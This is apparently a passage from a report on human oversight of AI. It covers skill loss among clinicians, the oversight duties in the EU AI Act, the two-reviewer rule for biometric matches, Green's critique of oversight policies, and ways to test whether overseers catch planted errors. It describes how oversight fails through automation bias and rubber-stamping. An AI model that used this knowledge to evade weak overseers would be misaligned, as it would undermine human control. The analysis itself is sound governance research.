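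*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) also measured time, in an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Individuals with a chatbot took about 16% less time than individuals without one, and their product ideas were about as good as those of two-person teams without one. The experiment had no AI-only group, so it again shows augmentation.

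The AI saved time there but added time to the Spanish consultations. A likely reason is that the chatbot wrote text that people would otherwise have written, while the medical assistant gave doctors more to read during a conversation they still had to have.

### What happens to people's skill

A team's advantage over its AI comes from the cases that only the person gets right, and there may be fewer of these if people stop practising. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an optimistic account of medical AI, cites evidence that doctors find more adenomas with this help.

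Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared doctors' unaided performance before and after four Polish centres introduced AI for some examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill.

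The study compared different patients at different times, so changes in workload or in who came for an examination could explain part of the fall. The results also don't show whether the doctors lost skill or were making less effort. A doctor used to a machine pointing things out may scan the screen less actively, and might recover quickly once it is removed.

How much this matters depends on how often people have to work without the AI. If it is always available and much better than they are, patients may lose little. If the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the loss directly reduces the number of cases that only the person gets right, which determines synergy. Suppose that number falls from ten to seven in the 100 invented cases, because neither the person nor the AI now gets the other three right. A person who still keeps 60% of those answers now corrects about four of the AI's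 errors instead of six. To beat the AI, they would have to adopt at least 16 of its 20 corrections, up from 15.

### Designs that may help

The most common suggestion is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, much as the radiologists in PRAIM did. This keeps the two opinions independent, gives people practice and leaves a record of who was right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) goes further, saying that a joint system should have rules set in advance for when to collect independent judgments and how to investigate disagreements.

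Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer isn't enough by itself. All seven clinical studies used this method, and four of the teams still did worse than their AI. People tend to defend an answer they have committed to, so the method guards against trusting the AI too much but may lead people to trust it too little. It also takes time, because the person works through every case in full.

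The right remedy depends on which mistake a team makes more often. Campagner and colleagues recommend monitoring how often people correct the AI's errors and how often they change its correct answers to wrong ones. If a hospital found that its radiologists rejected most of the AI's good advice, it could show them their past disagreements with the AI and who was right. If it found that they accepted bad advice, it could train them on examples of the AI's typical errors, or have the AI withhold its answer on cases where it is likely to fail.

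Explanations are a less certain remedy. The 2024 review found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found that they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. In the quiz tournament, players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer if the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, which they could check for themselves. A fluent explanation that nobody can check may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

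To protect its doctors' skills, a clinic could switch the AI off for a random sample of low-risk work. Patients in that sample might get slightly worse care, and someone would have to justify that to them. But the clinic would learn how well its doctors currently work alone. Without that information, it can't know whether they can still catch the AI's mistakes.

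## The EU AI Act: what the law demands of a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign competent people to oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list in the Act, or if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. National Law Review gives employment, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of listed uses, and medical devices as an example of products.

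AI that reads mammograms would usually fall into the product group. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, and the Act doesn't cover military systems such as Patriot.

These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 14, the main provision on human oversight.

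### What an overseer must be able to do

Suppose a company's recruiter oversees an AI system that ranks job applicants. The left column paraphrases the abilities listed in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the right column applies them to the recruiter.

| The overseer must be able to | For the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly | Know that it handles career breaks badly, and notice if it suddenly shortlists far fewer women |
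| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high ranking can make an ordinary CV look impressive |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability, a percentile or neither |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Read the CVs without the ranking, shortlist someone it rejected, or withdraw a rejection |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Pause the ranking so that new applications wait in a queue |

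Most of these powers are easy to build into software, but knowledge is harder to supply. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, many participants followed a wrong diagnosis despite warnings. A maker could arguably meet the second requirement by warning recruiters about automation bias, even if the warning made them no better at resisting it.

The law splits responsibility between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, by building in safeguards, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has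 reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg argues that the main responsibility lies with the provider, because the Act specifies little about technical design and leaves the provider to work out which measures are appropriate. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises the talk in which she made this argument.

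### Which arrangements the Act permits

Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves room for most of the arrangements compared so far. It doesn't require a person to approve every output. The table gives one reading of the article, which the courts haven't yet interpreted.

| Arrangement | Does it fit Article 14? |
|---|---|
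| Approval gate | Yes, if the person has the means to judge what they approve |
| Veto | Yes, if the person has enough time and information to use it |
| Limits | Yes, but someone must still monitor the system and be able to stop it |
| Triggered action | Often, though it is harder to justify if the system acts too fast for anyone to intervene |
| Partnership | Yes, with particular attention to automation bias |
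| Full consensus, where the machine can block the person | Doubtful, because the person must be able to override the output |

Under full consensus, the AI's refusal to shortlist an applicant would bind the recruiter, which Article 14 seems to rule out. The company could keep a weaker version in which the recruiter must pause and give a reason before overriding the AI's objection.

A European standard on human oversight should eventually make these requirements more specific. Systems that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. By October 2026, only one such standard had been published for the Act, on quality management. The oversight standard was still a draft, open for public comment until 7 October.

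DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Utah's daily review of acne prescriptions would be an example of the first, and PRAIM's alert to radiologists resembles the second. The draft also has a section on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which matters for triggers that act within a second or two.

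### Two people must confirm a match

Article 14(5) is the closest the Act comes to a consensus rule. It covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list of banned visitors. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), a copy of the legal text, excludes from this category systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates.

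The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The system can only propose a match, which two people must then confirm. Nobody has to check when it finds no match, so the rule protects people against false positives but not false negatives. The law therefore prioritises protecting innocent visitors, even though a banned one will sometimes get in.

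The protection a second reviewer adds depends on whether both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a stadium scans 50,000 visitors, ten of whom are banned. The system flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other visitors, or about 50 people. Each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of these false matches.

| Who must confirm a match | Innocent people wrongly identified |
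|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 |
| One reviewer | 10 |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 2 |
| Two reviewers, half of each one's errors shared | 5 |
| Two reviewers, the second copying the first | 10 |

The word "separately" should rule out the last row, but it can't guarantee that the reviewers' errors are independent, because both see the same two photographs and know that the system matched them. The system's false matches are also unusually difficult cases, since two people it confuses will often look alike to the reviewers as well. According to the official account, the units involved in the F/A-18 shootdown shared a mistake in much the same way.

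Reviewers might judge more independently if they saw the camera image next to several similar faces, without knowing which one the system had picked. The draft standard includes a section on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", so its drafters evidently saw the problem.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most damage in these settings, since it can lead to an arrest or a deportation. When police identify people from recordings after the event, Article 26 still bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. This safeguard is weaker than two separate confirmations, because one officer and one further piece of evidence might satisfy it.

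### When a score counts as a decision

EU law already used the word "solely" in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

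The wording gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process, because a decision made by a person isn't solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

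Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation of their score, because the lender that formally makes the decision can't explain it, and the agency that can would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked at who had real authority, even though the lender had formal authority.

The ruling sets no numerical threshold for how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. Counting how often staff agree with the score wouldn't measure their reliance on it, since a careful loan officer will often agree with a good score. A more informative test would be to give staff the same fictional applications with different scores attached. If nearly every decision changes with the score, the score is determining the outcome.

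The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act make no exemption for high-risk systems that have a person in the loop, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) points out. An employer therefore can't escape the rules by having a recruiter sign off on each AI ranking of job applicants. The guidelines aren't binding, and they cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements.

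The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a similar approach. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

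### Green's case against relying on overseers

These rules all assume that a properly equipped person can oversee an algorithm. In 2022, while the AI Act was still a proposal, the researcher Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveyed 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies let governments use algorithms for serious decisions on condition that people oversee them.
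2. That condition protects the public only if overseers can tell good outputs from bad ones and correct the bad ones.
3. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice and use their discretion inconsistently, and explanations of the algorithm's output haven't solved the problem.
4. The condition therefore gives the public little protection.
5. It still makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and it gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame when the systems cause harm.

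The third premise has plenty of support, including Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, but it isn't true of every task. Clinicians and AI reading spinal X-rays together did better than either did alone, so some people can correct an AI's mistakes without overturning too many of its right answers. Green's argument still holds, because it depends only on the claim that policymakers rely on oversight without checking whether it works for the task.

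The fifth premise is harder to establish. It implies that without the promise of oversight, some agencies would have rejected the algorithm or fixed it before using it. But others might have used the same algorithm without any oversight, and for them even a weak overseer could be an improvement.

The final Act also addresses part of the objection. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and risk management. A provider can't lawfully sell an unreliable system on the grounds that someone will be watching it. Manheim and Homewood still object that the Act presents oversight as effective "without evidence" and leaves standards bodies to work out what would make it so. They accept that a person in the loop can provide effective control, but only with deliberate design and a substantive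 argument that the particular system achieves it.

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

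The main advantage of this approach is that it puts the burden of proof on the agency. But it would be slow, and reviewers would need enough expertise to spot weak evidence. A trial with well-rested volunteers may be weak evidence of how tired staff in a benefits office would perform at the end of the week.

### What makes an overseer effective

Some researchers accept much of Green's evidence but treat it as a list of problems to fix. In work summarised by Langer and colleagues, Sarah Sterz and others argue that an overseer is effective only if three conditions hold:

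- They have enough control over the system and its effects.
- They can find out what they need to know about the situation.
- They have fitting intentions for the role, which rules out someone who just wants to clear the queue.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, so they met the first condition in a narrow sense, but they failed the second. The recruiter could fail the third if the company pays a bonus for filling jobs quickly. Sterz and colleagues group the factors that help or hinder an overseer into the system's technical design, the individual and the working environment, and training addresses only some of these factors.

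The EDPS makes a similar case by listing assumptions that tend to fail, including the assumption that an overseer has the authority to decide. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so its members could not have fixed the problem just by understanding it.

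Another of these assumptions is that a system will hand over to a person when it meets something unusual. The EDPS points out that a system may detect high uncertainty and carry on, unless its designers have given it a way to pass the case to a person. The EDPS suggests that software for assessing welfare claims should alert an official if, for instance, a claimant's income records conflict with what they declared.

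Green and his critics agree that overseers should have real power and good information, but they disagree about what should happen when nobody knows whether an overseer is effective. Green's proposal would bar the agency from using the algorithm until it had found out. The AI Act lets a provider sell a high-risk system once it has met the requirements, and it isn't yet clear how much evidence about overseers' performance those requirements involve.

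### Who takes the blame

When something goes wrong, an ineffective overseer can still take the blame as the person nearest the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then made serious errors in handling the aircraft, but they had to take over abruptly, with confusing information and little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed that handover.

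Sterz and colleagues' account helps explain why this is unfair. They argue that an overseer is effective exactly when that person is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A well-meaning person who lacked the control or information to prevent a harm therefore wasn't responsible for it, even if their name is on the approval. Blaming them also does little to prevent further harm, because the next person in the job will have the same screen and two minutes.

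On paper, the AI Act avoids making the overseer take the blame for the system's failures. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on the provider and the deployer, so a recruiter who approves a discriminatory ranking hasn't personally broken either article. But the Act doesn't stop a company from disciplining the recruiter, or from telling the public that a human made the final decision.

The logs could help either side. They might show only that the recruiter clicked "confirm", or they might also show that 400 applications arrived that morning and the recruiter had 20 seconds for each. In the second case, the company would find it hard to argue that it had given the recruiter the "necessary support".

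Providers and deployers can also blame each other, since a provider may leave some safeguards to the deployer. The draft standard's rules on such safeguards include "limitations on residual risk", which suggests that a provider couldn't leave all the dangerous parts to deployers.

### Testing for presence or for detection

The easiest compliance check is whether an overseer exists. An inspector could look for a name, a training certificate, a written procedure and a stop button, but a recruiter who approves every ranking unread could pass all of these checks. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

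The alternative, which Langer and colleagues suggest, is to count how many wrong outputs overseers detect and override, and to compare different oversight designs. One method is to mix known errors into the normal work, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment.

Measuring how many errors overseers catch isn't enough, because they can also change correct outputs to wrong ones. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 shortlisting decisions and gets 200 wrong. The table shows how many decisions are wrong after each of four hypothetical recruiters has reviewed them.

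| Errors the recruiter corrects | Correct decisions the recruiter spoils | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (approves everything) | 0% | 200 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 129 |
| 60% | 1% | 178 |
| 60% | 5% | 570 |

The last three recruiters detect errors equally well, but one of them nearly triples the number of wrong decisions. Since most of the AI's decisions are right, overriding even a small share of them adds many errors. A fair test would include correct outputs as well as planted errors, and give extra weight to the most harmful mistakes.

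The test would also need to be fairly large. An overseer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. A small firm may not handle enough cases to learn much about its own staff, so the provider might have to run tests across many customers. Those results would show whether the design can work, but not whether a particular recruiter has the time and authority to use it.

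Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which suggests judging compliance by results. But it also lists what overseers must be able to do, which could support judging compliance by their training and equipment. The draft standard has a section on testing for automation bias, so the final version may require at least some evidence of how people behave.

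A test based on individual errors would miss some failures. If an AI shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, each rejection may look defensible, and a careful recruiter reading one CV at a time could approve them all. The recruiter would need to see the totals, so a good test would also plant a skewed pattern across several hundred applications and record how long it took anyone to notice.
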